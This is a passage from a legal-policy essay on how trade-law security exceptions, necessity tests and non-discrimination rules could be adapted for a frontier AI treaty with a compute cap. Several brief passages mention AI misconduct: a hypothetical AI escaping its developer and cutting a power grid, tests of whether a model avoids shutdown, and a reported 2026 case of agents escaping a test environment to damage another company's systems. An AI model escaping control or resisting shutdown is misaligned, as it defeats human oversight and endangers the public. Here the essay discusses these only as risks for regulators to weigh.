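The remaining heading in paragraph (b) is for action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". By design it is of little use in ordinary peacetime, and it also fits loss of control badly. If an AI system escaped its developer and shut down a country's power grid, that would be an emergency, but a panel might not regard it as one in international relations if no other state was involved. The security exception in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries including China, would handle that case better because it adds national emergencies and the protection of critical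 infrastructure such as communications, power and water.

Paragraph (c) allows a state to act to meet its obligations under the UN Charter for international peace and security, usually by carrying out a binding decision of the Security Council. The Council could order an embargo on AI chips, but the United States and China can each veto one. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, may already cover some models. It requires every state to control technology that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and its definition of that technology includes items on national control lists. A state that listed a model with dangerous biological capabilities could argue that its export ban carried out the resolution, though no panel has considered that argument.

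### How panels have read the clause

For seventy years no panel interpreted Article XXI. The closest the GATT came was in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences (Jaffe 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). Czechoslovakia warned that practically everything could count as "war potential". Members rejected the complaint 17 to 1, without explaining what would fall outside the exception.

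The first ruling came in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had stopped some Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and had forced others to detour through Belarus. It argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a state invoked Article XXI, and did not try to show that the restrictions were consistent with the GATT. The United States, a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that there were no legal criteria for judging the matter.

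The panel saw three possible readings of "which it considers". The phrase might let the state decide only whether a measure was necessary, or also what its security interests were, or also whether one of the listed circumstances existed. The panel rejected the widest reading, because a list meant to limit a state's discretion would be useless if the state could decide for itself whether its case was on the list. The negotiating record supported this conclusion, since the American delegate had explained in 1947 that an exception for any measure relating to security interests "would permit anything under the sun".

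The resulting test divides the decision between the panel and the state:

1. The panel decides whether a listed circumstance exists. An emergency in international relations means armed conflict, the threat of it, or serious tension, crisis or instability in or around the state. Political or economic differences are not enough.
2. The state identifies the essential security interests at stake, which must concern protecting its territory and people from external threats or keeping order at home. It must do so in good faith and may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
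3. The panel asks whether the measure is at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.
4. If so, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia passed the panel's test, mainly because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict. The panel accepted a very vague account of Russia's interests as "minimally satisfactory". It did not ask whether Russia could have protected its border with less damage to trade, as a panel would have done under Article XX.

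*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) showed that a state could fail the plausibility step. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017, citing terrorism and extremism. The Qatari sports broadcaster beIN then could not find Saudi lawyers to act against beoutQ, a channel that was pirating its programmes, and the Saudi authorities refused to prosecute beoutQ. The panel applied the same test under the security clause of the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has the same wording. It accepted that stopping Saudi lawyers from representing a Qatari client could be part of a policy of ending all contact. But prosecuting beoutQ required no contact with Qataris, and the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries. The panel found no plausible link between refusing to prosecute beoutQ and protecting Saudi Arabia from terrorism.

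The United States lost two sets of disputes in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each challenged its extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. In the report on China's complaint, which the WTO (2022) issued on 9 December, the panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations. According to Jaffe, the panel objected that general concerns about military supply and metals for critical infrastructure did not amount to an emergency, not that the duties lacked a link to American security.

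The other dispute was about a rule the United States adopted in response to Beijing's suppression of Hong Kong's autonomy, which required goods made in the territory to be labelled "China". The panel accepted that the United States and other countries were highly concerned about human rights there, but found that the situation had not reached "a threshold of requisite gravity", as quoted in The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022). In Jaffe's account, the panel was looking for something close to a breakdown in relations between states.

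By this standard, rivalry over AI is not an emergency. The United States and China compete intensely and restrict each other's technology, but they also trade and hold summits, and they have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. To find an emergency, a panel would need evidence of a much more serious breakdown in relations, such as a military confrontation over Taiwan.

### The American objection and the missing appeals

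The United States has never accepted this line of rulings. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) told the origin-marking panel that security was not for the WTO to review. USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) describes the scope of a state's security interests as an "inherently political and subjective judgment". In the steel dispute with Norway, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* argues that the words about war and emergency limit when a state may act, not which interests it may protect. On that view, a crisis over one border could justify unrelated restrictions.

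The panels' reading of the text is stronger. The United States has no good explanation of why the drafters included a list, and its delegation proposed the wording and explained in 1947 why it needed limits. The practical objection to review is more serious, because trade panellists have no intelligence services and paragraph (a) lets a state keep its evidence secret. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has defined how this right affects review of the security defence. To avoid disclosing anything, Russia described its emergency to the panel as a "hypothetical question".

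This difficulty would be worse under an AI treaty. A government might say that it had to exceed the compute cap because a rival was secretly training a dangerous model, but refuse to reveal its evidence. Reviewers would then have to either trust the claim or reject one that might be true.

A WTO ruling takes effect only when the members adopt it, which they cannot do while an appeal is pending. As Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO rejects US ‘Made in China’ labeling on Hong Kong goods* explains, the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, so nobody is left to hear appeals. A losing government can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing, a practice trade lawyers call "appealing into the void".

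Neither side appealed the Russian ruling, and the members adopted it in April 2019. Saudi Arabia appealed the ruling in its dispute with Qatar, but the two countries later restored relations and settled. Qatar ended the case in April 2022 without asking the members to adopt the ruling. The United States appealed the steel ruling, which therefore remained unadopted (Kobayashi 2024, *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*). It also appealed the origin-marking ruling, having already announced that it would keep the labels whatever the panel decided.

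Members have adopted only one of these rulings, and the state that invoked the security exception won that case. The test is now fairly clear, but none of these rulings has forced a government to withdraw a measure. An AI treaty that provided for review would need a review body that no single party could disable by blocking appointments.

### China's complaint about chip controls

China's dispute with the United States over chips could be the first real test of the heading for military supplies. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. The rules also cover some products made abroad with American technology and limit how Americans may help Chinese chip factories.

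China complained to the WTO that December. It mainly claims that the United States treats exports to China worse than exports to other countries and restricts the quantity of goods exported. China also quotes an American statute that refers to maintaining US "leadership" in science and technology. It argues that the United States is pursuing a commercial aim under a security label, which the panel in the Russian case said a state could not do in good faith.

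The United States agreed to talks but answered that national security was a political matter beyond the WTO's authority. USTR repeated the point in its letter on Taiwan's request to join the talks. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending, and Jaffe, writing in 2026, found that it had not reached a panel, although China had expanded its complaint in January 2025. China may see little point in winning a ruling that the United States could block by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. It has also used export controls of its own, on gallium, germanium and other materials, and might not want a strict precedent.

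Jaffe expects the United States to meet most of the test easily. Governments have so far had little trouble persuading panels that their security interests were essential, and denying chips to China is a plausible way to limit its military. Proving an emergency would be the hard part after the losses of 2022, so he thinks the United States should rely on the exception for military supplies instead. Reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls would help its case. He rates the American defence somewhere between a close call and likely to succeed. It is also uncertain whether the controls breach the GATT at all, since no panel has ruled on that question for export controls of this type.

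The question is close because of the phrase "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", which some trade scholars read as a purpose test. Under this reading, a state must show that the trade it restricts is meant to supply a military, and that it had reason to believe so when it acted. Showing that a military could use the goods is not enough. For a licensing system, the test would have two stages. The government could put a chip on its control list if it had evidence of a military use, but to refuse a licence, it would need grounds to think that the particular shipment was likely to end up with the military.

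Kentaro Ikeda, whose work Jaffe discusses, proposes a looser test with three factors: how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how sensitive and widely used it is, and whether the restricting state is involved in military tension. He would treat a chip built to military specifications as an implement of war, but would look more closely at where an ordinary commercial chip was going, however powerful it was.

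A rule under which officials refuse licences to almost every Chinese buyer would have difficulty passing the strict version, because it would block hospitals as well as missile laboratories. The United States would reply that China deliberately draws on civilian companies for its armed forces, so officials can infer very little from the fact that a buyer is civilian. That argument is reasonable for large data centres, which can do work for anyone, but weak for a single chip in a hospital scanner. The United States would have a better chance under Ikeda's version, because a high risk of diversion could replace proof about each shipment.

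The purpose test gives different results for chips, weights and online access:

- An army needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, so an official can ask about large orders and let small ones through.
- One copy of the weights is enough to supply an army permanently. Even a small chance of diversion might justify refusing a sale to a civilian buyer.
- A customer who uses a model online never holds the weights, and the developer can monitor the account and close it. A government would find it hard to show that such access supplied an army unless it had evidence about that customer, and a ban on all foreign users, like the US order of June 2026, would be harder still to defend on this ground.

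All of this is inference, because no panel has applied the military-supplies heading to any product. The test also excludes several reasons governments now give for controlling AI. American officials have defended the chip controls partly as a way to limit repression in China, but a model that helps police censor the internet does not supply an army. A government would have to defend a control aimed at repression as protecting public morals.

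### Leaving security out altogether

Existing AI law has mostly avoided the question of who decides by placing defence and security outside its scope. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence matters completely. A party also doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. Critics can cite that understanding, but the convention's own duties and oversight do not apply.

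The EU's AI Act, a regulation rather than a treaty, excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company. The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the convention's, which covers "matters relating to" defence. According to the Act's recitals, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes stays within the Act's scope, and a military system has to comply if someone later uses it for civilian purposes.

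There were good reasons for both exclusions. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU could hardly have legislated on it. Both instruments mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI in areas such as hiring or policing. The laws of war still apply when an army uses AI to choose targets.

A frontier AI treaty, by contrast, would limit how states and companies develop the most capable systems, because a failure in one country could hurt people in all the others. If a defence ministry trains a model above the compute cap and loses control of it, the model is no safer for being military. It may well be more dangerous, since a defence ministry is more likely to connect it to weapons or train it to break into networks, and secrecy keeps out independent testers who might have noticed a problem. The laws of war govern targeting, but no treaty yet limits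 the training of such a model.

A state that invokes a security exception in a trade agreement is usually protecting itself from someone else, and its trading partners lose money if it is wrong. Under a compute cap, the state invoking the exception may itself be the source of the danger. It gains all of the military advantage from the model it trains but bears only part of the risk, so it has a reason to underestimate the risk even if it is sincere.

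Letting each state decide for itself also makes it more likely that at least one will make a mistake. Suppose five states can train above the cap, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous run is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a reviewer catches half of these errors before training starts, each state's chance falls to 5% and the combined chance to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These figures are invented, and states that copy each other's reasoning would not make independent errors. But in any group of states where each can act alone, the level of risk for everyone depends on the most optimistic state.

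An exclusion would also weaken verification. Inspectors can enforce a cap only if they know roughly where the large clusters of chips are. If a large military site were off limits, a state could complete a forbidden training run there, and inspecting civilian sites would not reveal it.

### Whether the major powers would sign

Defenders of an exclusion reply that without one, the countries that matter will not join. Governments' positions in past disputes offer plenty of evidence for this. The United States has rejected outside review of its security decisions for decades, and after the origin-marking ruling a spokesman said that it would "not cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters". Russia and Saudi Arabia took similar positions when defending themselves. China has told panels that they may review security claims, but it also urged "extreme caution" and spoke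 of a state's "sole discretion" over its security interests. A treaty that covered only civilian AI but included the United States and China might do more good than a stricter one without them.

The evidence comes from trade, however, and the same governments have accepted much more intrusive rules in arms control. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds their armed forces, has no general security exception and gives inspectors access to military sites. These governments insisted instead on a right to withdraw, which a party can use on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Each state also makes that decision for itself, but it must tell the other parties and can benefit only by leaving the treaty.

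By the 1990s, the major powers no longer thought chemical weapons very useful, whereas many officials think frontier AI will decide the next war. This makes the chemical weapons precedent weaker, and it would be rash to assume that either the United States or China would soon accept inspectors in its military data centres. Still, major powers have accepted limits on their armed forces when they wanted the same limits on their rivals and could check that the rivals were complying. An AI treaty that excluded defence would not give them that reason to join.

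### Four ways to write the clause

Drafters can choose among four main options. The results in the last column assume a peacetime training run above the compute cap.

| Option | Existing example | Who decides | Result for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Council of Europe convention, on national defence | Nobody has to, because no duty applies | Lawful if it is military, and inspectors stay outside |
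| Self-judging exception | USMCA | The state, perhaps subject to good faith | Lawful if the state considers that its security requires it |
| Closed list | GATT Article XXI, RCEP | A tribunal decides whether a listed situation exists, and the state decides what is necessary | Unlawful unless the list has a peacetime heading that fits |
| Reviewable exception | Investment treaties that omit "it considers" | A tribunal decides every element | Lawful only if the state proves that security required it |

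The USMCA's essential security clause omits the GATT's list and lets a party apply measures that it considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests. A tribunal could still review whether the party acted in good faith, since that duty applies to every treaty. The United States ruled out even that review in its trade agreement with Peru, where a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Since drafters can make a clause wholly self-judging in explicit terms, it is harder to read the GATT's exception that way.

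If the exception leaves out "it considers", judges can decide for themselves whether a measure was necessary. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) reached this conclusion in 1986 about a treaty between the United States and Nicaragua, after comparing its simple reference to "necessary" measures with the GATT's wording. Investment tribunals took a similar approach in the Devas and Deutsche Telekom awards against India. This option would best protect a compute cap, but judges would have to second-guess a government about its own defence, and the United States would find it the hardest to accept.

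A closed list of security exceptions looks like the best compromise, provided it names situations rather than technologies. The GATT could safely list fissionable materials because most trade does not involve them, but an AI treaty that listed "frontier models" or "advanced chips" would exempt what it is meant to govern. The list should also exclude an ordinary lead in AI, because otherwise Bessent's argument about the American lead would justify any training run.

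Three situations seem to justify a security exception to a compute cap. The first is an armed attack on the state. The second is a continuing attack by AI systems on the state's essential services, if the state needs a larger model to stop it. The third is a finding by the treaty's inspectors that another party has exceeded the cap. This third situation addresses the fear of being cheated, which is probably the main reason a government would want a security exception, and it makes the exception depend on evidence that both sides can see. A state that had only secret intelligence of cheating would have to request an inspection first, and some governments would refuse this condition because of the delay.

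The exception should also lift only the cap. If inspectors kept their access during a run under the exception, the other parties would at least know the run's size and purpose, and they could plan for an accident.

The other duties need different wording. For disclosure, a clause like paragraph (a) of Article XXI is too broad, but a state has an interest in keeping some facts from its rivals. The treaty could let it withhold those facts from other governments and the public as long as it showed them to inspectors bound to secrecy. For trade and access, a list like the GATT's would be enough if it included the purpose test. A government could then refuse chips or weights to a foreign army, but not to a whole country merely because that country has an army.

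## Proving that a measure is necessary when the harm has not happened

A government that invokes a public purpose rather than security usually has to prove that its measure was necessary. It can rarely prove this for a frontier AI measure by pointing to victims, because the measure is meant to prevent a harm that has not yet happened. How much the government has to prove depends first on the words in the exception that link the measure to its purpose.

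The table ranks four common linking phrases from most to least demanding. In each case, a government has blocked a foreign model because it might help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

| Linking words | Where treaties use them | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "necessary to" | GATT and GATS exceptions for morals and for life or health | The block reduces the danger, and no milder measure, such as a filter on dangerous requests, would do as well |
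| "relating to" | GATT exception for exhaustible natural resources | The block has a close and genuine link to the danger, even if a filter might have been enough |
| "designed to" | Investment treaties, on regulation that is not a taking | The text and structure of the order aim at the danger |
| "it considers necessary" | GATT security exception | The government acted in good faith, and the link to its security is at least plausible |

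The test loosens most between "necessary to" and "relating to", because a tribunal has to consider whether a milder measure would have worked only under "necessary to". Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns against many WTO rules, calculates that governments failed at this stage in 61% of cases under "necessary" and 37.5% under "relating to". This suggests that the wording matters, but the second figure probably rests on very few cases (three failures in eight would produce it), and the two groups of governments were defending different kinds of measure.

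*WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel 2022), a report for the same group, counts only two successes in 48 attempts to use the GATT and GATS exceptions. Not every failure was due to the necessity test, since the United States and Brazil both passed it in the disputes described below and then lost on discrimination.

"Necessary to" seems a better phrase than "relating to" for exceptions to trade duties in an AI treaty, provided the treaty also specifies what evidence a government may use. Governments could lose fewer cases under "relating to", but a tribunal would then lose its best means of exposing protectionism, which is to ask why the government did not choose a milder measure.

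### The steps of the test

In *US – Gambling*, Antigua complained about three American federal statutes that prohibited remote gambling, and the United States pleaded public morals and public order. The WTO Appellate Body held in 2005 that necessity is an objective standard. A government's own account of its law counts as evidence, but the panel has to judge for itself. It does so in four steps:

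1. It asks how important the aim is. The panel considered protection against fraud, money laundering and underage gambling to be "vital and important in the highest degree".
2. It asks how much the measure contributes to the aim. An outright ban was bound to help with most of the problems the United States had named. On organised crime, the United States had no concrete evidence that remote gambling was especially vulnerable, and the panel gave it no credit.
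3. It asks how much the measure restricts trade. The ban had a significant effect, but the panel gave this little weight because remote gambling was fast, anonymous, international and easy for new suppliers to enter.
4. It compares the measure with alternatives. An alternative counts only if the government could adopt it without prohibitive cost or substantial technical difficulty, and if it would still provide the level of protection the government wants.

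The defending government has to present enough evidence on the first three points to make its measure look necessary. It doesn't have to rule out every possible alternative. The complaining government must propose an alternative, and the defending government then has to show why that alternative would be inadequate.

In *US – Gambling*, the panel ruled against the United States for refusing to hold talks with Antigua as an alternative to its ban. The Appellate Body reversed this because talks have an uncertain outcome and can't be compared with a ban. Antigua had raised no other alternative that the panel accepted, so the Appellate Body found the ban necessary.

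Online access to a frontier model resembles remote gambling in the respects that helped the United States. Under the ruling, a complaining state also could not defeat an AI measure simply by arguing that the two governments should first have tried to agree on a testing standard. If the drafters of an AI treaty want governments to consult before they act, they will have to make consultation a separate duty.

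### Proof before the results are visible

*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) is more useful for AI, because Brazil had to defend a measure whose effects nobody had quantified. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread and have a shorter life than new ones. Piles of discarded tyres can catch fire, and mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria breed in them. The European Communities objected that the panel had never established how many waste tyres the ban would prevent.

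The WTO Appellate Body placed "necessary" on a scale from "making a contribution" to "indispensable", considerably closer to "indispensable". Since an import ban is about as restrictive as a trade measure can be, Brazil had to show that its ban was likely to make a material contribution. It could use projections, or reasoning from hypotheses "that are tested and supported by sufficient evidence". The ruling gives measures against climate change as an example of a policy whose results can be seen only over time.

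The panel had tested each step of Brazil's reasoning. Buyers who could not get imported retreads would buy new tyres, which last longer, or tyres retreaded in Brazil from casings used there. Brazil had the factories to retread them, and the new tyres on sale were good enough to retread later. Fewer tyres would therefore become waste, so there would be fewer places for fires to start and mosquitoes to breed. The Appellate Body said that estimates would have strengthened the argument but did not require them.

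The Appellate Body also accepted the panel's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Landfill and incineration carried their own health risks, and recycling was too expensive to deal with enough tyres. Collection schemes were already part of Brazil's policy, and replacing one part with another would have weakened the whole policy. By the same reasoning, a government that already requires incident reports from AI developers could argue that the reports complement a restriction and cannot replace it.

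A government that blocked a model over pathogens could build a similar chain:

- The model gives a novice help that works. Researchers could test this with volunteers and harmless organisms.
- The block keeps people from using the model. The government could measure how many still reach it through foreign connections.
- Those people cannot get equivalent help elsewhere. Testers could try the other available models.

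The last link will often be the weakest. If anyone can download the weights of an equally capable model, the block may contribute very little. Under the Brazilian ruling, a marginal contribution does not justify a ban.

Loss of control is harder to fit into such a chain because the argument would have a gap at the end, which Brazil's did not. Testers can observe whether a model tries to avoid being shut down in a simulated environment, but they cannot safely test whether it would succeed in the real world.

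### Choosing a level of protection

A state's right to choose its level of protection can decide whether an alternative measure would have been enough. France had banned most uses of asbestos, and Canada argued in *EC – Asbestos* (2001) that rules for safe handling, which it called "controlled use", would have sufficed. The WTO Appellate Body answered that France was entitled to aim to stop the spread of asbestos-related health risks completely. Even careful handling could leave a significant risk of disease, and it was doubtful that builders and people doing home repairs would handle it carefully. France could not reasonably be expected to adopt an alternative that would continue the risk it wanted to stop.

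Canada also wanted the panel to quantify the danger. The Appellate Body held that a government may assess a risk in words or in figures, and may rely in good faith on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected.

The closest equivalent of controlled use for a frontier model is a set of safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring. A government that aims to stop models from giving any help with pathogens could reject these safeguards if testers had found ways around them.

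*The meaning of 'necessary' in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV* (2007) argues that the Appellate Body says it balances costs against benefits but never does, because it also lets each state choose its own level of protection. On that reading, the necessity test is easier to pass than it looks, since a government could rule out almost any less restrictive alternative by declaring that it tolerates no risk.

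Tribunals can check whether such a declaration is sincere. In an earlier dispute about beef sales in Korea, the Appellate Body said that if a state uses milder rules against similar illegal conduct, a milder alternative may well be available. A government that lets its own companies sell equally capable models with filters would find it hard to argue that filters on foreign models are inadequate.

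A state's right to choose its own acceptable level of risk would do more harm in an exception to the compute cap than it does in trade law. A state could declare that it tolerates no risk of cyberattack and that only a model trained above 10²⁶ FLOP can provide that protection. Other countries would then bear part of the larger model's risk. The treaty should therefore set the acceptable level of risk itself, and test necessity by the danger the training run creates for everyone else instead of by how much the measure restricts trade. *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* offers some support for this approach, since the Appellate Body said that nobody can sensibly compare two measures while ignoring the risks of one of them.

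### Where AI strains the test

Suppose one group of experts thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an AI system will cause a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. A second group puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, which gives 100 deaths, and a third at 1 in 100, which gives 10,000. A measure that halved the risk would save an average of 500, 50 or 5,000 lives a year, depending on which group is right. The figures are invented, but a tenfold change in the estimated chance always changes the expected number of lives saved tenfold, so a tribunal would have trouble judging whether the measure's contribution was material.

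The *Asbestos* ruling allows a government to act on the highest of these estimates, provided its experts are qualified and respected. That carried little risk in the asbestos case, because international bodies had recognised since 1977 that the type in dispute causes cancer. AI experts disagree much more widely, so a government could find a respected source for almost any estimate, and the ruling would give a tribunal little basis for rejecting it.

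Waiting would not settle the disagreement soon. If the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the probability of ten years without one is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. If the annual chance is 1 in 100, that probability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Ten years without a disaster would improve the odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1, so a complainant's argument that nothing has gone wrong yet is weak.

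The developer's test results and usage logs may contain better evidence. But the defending government has the burden of proof, and the developer may be in another country and refuse to share these records. A treaty could let the tribunal assume that withheld evidence would have supported the restriction, if the request was specific and the defending government had offered to keep the material confidential. Without such a rule, a developer could help its home government win the case by withholding evidence.

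Evaluations also go out of date quickly, because each covers a particular version of a model with particular tools. The Appellate Body confirmed in the tyres dispute that panels may consider evidence that appears after a case begins, so they can at least look at newer tests. This could help a developer that has fixed a fault as much as a government whose fears have grown.

*International Trade Law and Data Ethics* points out that trade panels also have little technical expertise. It advises them not to redo a government's assessment from scratch and to use expert opinions cautiously. It also warns that some measures may not achieve their aim. For example, experts dispute whether access to source code reveals why a system makes biased decisions, and such access could make self-driving cars less secure. A panel that simply deferred to the regulator would miss such problems.

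### Acting on insufficient evidence

The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, usually called the SPS Agreement, already contains an exception for missing evidence. It covers food safety and the protection of people, animals and plants from pests and diseases. Governments normally need sufficient scientific evidence for their restrictions, but Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally under four conditions:

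1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the information available, including information from international organisations and from other countries' measures.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government that fails any one of these loses the exemption, as the WTO Appellate Body ruled in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999). Japan had required exporters to test their pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit and nut. The information it then collected did not address whether variety affected how well a treatment worked. Japan had also failed to review the rule within a reasonable time, although the missing evidence would have been relatively easy to gather.

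Japan asked the Appellate Body to interpret the duty to have sufficient evidence in light of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments need not wait for full certainty before acting against serious harm. The Appellate Body repeated its earlier view that the principle does not by itself justify a measure that breaches the agreement.

In *Japan – Apples* (2003), Japan lost on the first condition. It had restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and argued that some uncertainty remained despite 200 years of studies and experience. The WTO Appellate Body distinguished uncertainty from insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. The research on apples did allow one, and indicated that the risk was negligible. A large body of research could still be insufficient if it had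 produced no reliable answer.

Prevost (2005) concluded that these rulings confined precaution almost entirely to Article 5.7. A commentary on the apples case, *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*, argues that the agreement naturally leaves room for precaution when the probabilities themselves are in doubt, and that the evidence on at least one issue in the case was ambiguous in this way. A 2008 ruling on hormone-treated beef slightly loosened the first condition by accepting that new findings can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient.

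An AI treaty could adapt Article 5.7. Loss of control would probably meet the first condition, because researchers have run many tests without finding an agreed way to turn the results into a probability. Help with cyberattacks might not, since testers can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network. A measure against cyberattacks would then have to pass the ordinary necessity test, which is reasonable when the evidence exists. The 2008 ruling would help a government if a model that had passed its tests behaved dangerously once people were using it.

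The duty to seek information would need rewriting for frontier AI. The SPS Agreement places this duty on the government that imposes the measure, and does not require any particular result. For a frontier model, that government may be able to do little except ask the developer. The clause could require the government to request specified tests and access, let it keep the restriction if the developer refuses, and oblige it to reconsider promptly once it has the results.

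### Precaution as a cover for protectionism

METI, Japan's trade ministry, warns that unlimited freedom to regulate would invite protectionism under the pretext of policy aims such as conservation. A precautionary exception makes such a pretext easier to use, because the government does not have to show how likely the danger is. There will always be some open question about the safety of frontier models, and a government could cite it to block a foreign model until a domestic company catches up.

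Defenders of precaution can reply that the measure is provisional and that the government has to look for the missing evidence. Japan's defeat over variety testing supports them, since the Appellate Body examined what Japan had done to resolve its doubts. This reply is good when a barrier lasts for years but weaker for frontier models, because a six-month block could cover most of a model's commercial life and end before any tribunal ruled.

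A fixed expiry date for the restriction would help. The treaty could also require the government to say at the outset which findings would lead it to lift the restriction. A regulator with a genuine concern should usually be able to do this, but it would be awkward for one that was waiting for a domestic competitor to emerge.

The precautionary exception should apply only to measures that restrict AI. Otherwise, a state could argue that it does not know what its rival is training and must exceed the compute cap as a precaution. But nobody knows what a model above the cap would do either, which is one reason for the cap.

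### Evidence an AI clause could accept

No trade tribunal appears to have weighed evidence about a frontier model, so any standard for an AI clause has to be inferred from rulings on other risks. *US – Gambling* suggests that the government should link its evidence to each danger it names. Proof that a model creates a risk of fraud, for example, should not count as proof that it creates a risk of loss of control.

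Evaluation results would often be the most direct evidence. A usable report would identify the model version, the tools and safeguards it had, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. A model that fails a short test may succeed with better instructions or retraining, so finding a dangerous ability generally proves more than failing to find one. If the developer refuses access, the clause could allow results from a comparable model as evidence.

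Incident reports can show that part of a feared chain of events has already happened outside a test. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence that AI agents can escape a testing environment and damage someone else's systems. The attack does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, or that another company's agents would do the same. A tribunal should give more weight to reports that an outside investigator has checked, because developers have reasons to leave out embarrassing details.

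Independent experts could help connect these tests and incidents to harms that have not occurred. An AI clause should keep the rule that a government may rely on a qualified minority of experts, but those experts should publish their reasoning, say what evidence would change their estimates, and declare any ties to the developer or its competitors. A tribunal could then examine each step of the argument, as the panel did in the case on Brazil's tyres, without deciding whether the probability of harm is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

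## Non-discrimination between countries, companies and users

A government can prove that a measure is necessary and still lose its case if the measure exempts someone who poses the same danger. In *US – Gambling*, the American ban on remote betting passed the necessity test. But another federal statute appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet, and the United States could not show that it treated foreign and domestic bookmakers alike. Brazil lost a case over its import ban on retreaded tyres because it exempted retreads from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. The WTO Appellate Body held that a reason for discriminating has to relate to the aim of the measure. Brazil's ban aimed to prevent the fires and malaria linked to waste tyres, and obeying the tribunal did not serve that aim, because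 retreads from Uruguay become waste as quickly as those from Europe.

Both governments failed to satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph of the list of exceptions. It forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail". An AI treaty would need a broader rule, because governments now also decide which companies may release a model and which people may use it.

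### Four comparisons

| Who is compared | What trade law requires | A case from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign and domestic | Imported goods get treatment no worse than like domestic goods; for services, only in sectors where the state has promised this | A regulator tests foreign models before release but not its own country's |
| One treaty party and another | An advantage for one member goes to all, apart from trade blocs and a few other cases | An exporter sells chips to one member and refuses another |
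| Parties and non-parties | WTO members owe outsiders nothing under WTO law, but a non-party to an AI treaty may well be a WTO member | Members share models only among themselves |
| One company or user and another | No general protection, unless the difference follows nationality | A government suspends one developer's model and leaves a rival's comparable model alone |

Trade law gives foreign users little protection, because it mainly protects foreign sellers. If a government forbids its own developer to serve customers abroad, those customers can't rely on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services and suppliers from other countries. The GATT restricts export bans, but only on goods, and a chatbot used over the internet probably doesn't count as a good. A treaty that promised access to models would need its own rule for users.

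Discrimination can be in the text of a measure or only in its effects. The EU's ban on seal products, the subject of *EC – Seals*, made an exception for hunts by Inuit communities. Nearly all of Greenland's products qualified and most of Canada's and Norway's did not, so the Appellate Body found discrimination even though the rule named no country. A duty to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would likewise fall almost entirely on American and Chinese developers. That is acceptable if danger rises with compute, but it would look much worse if the government imposing the duty had set the threshold just above its own largest model.

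### What makes two models alike

Trade tribunals usually decide whether products are "like" by comparing their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and consumers' preferences. In the asbestos dispute, the Appellate Body added that a product's danger to health counts in this comparison, and found that Canada had not shown that asbestos fibres were like the safer fibres that competed with them. By analogy, two chatbots that write equally good letters may still be unlike if only one can plan a cyberattack.

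Capability is therefore the natural place to start, but it isn't enough, as the two Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June 2026 show. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. The two would seem quite different to someone using them online, but not to someone who stole the weights and could run the model without the classifiers. A rule about online access should therefore compare models with their safeguards in place, while a rule about theft should ignore the classifiers and compare how well developers protect the weights.

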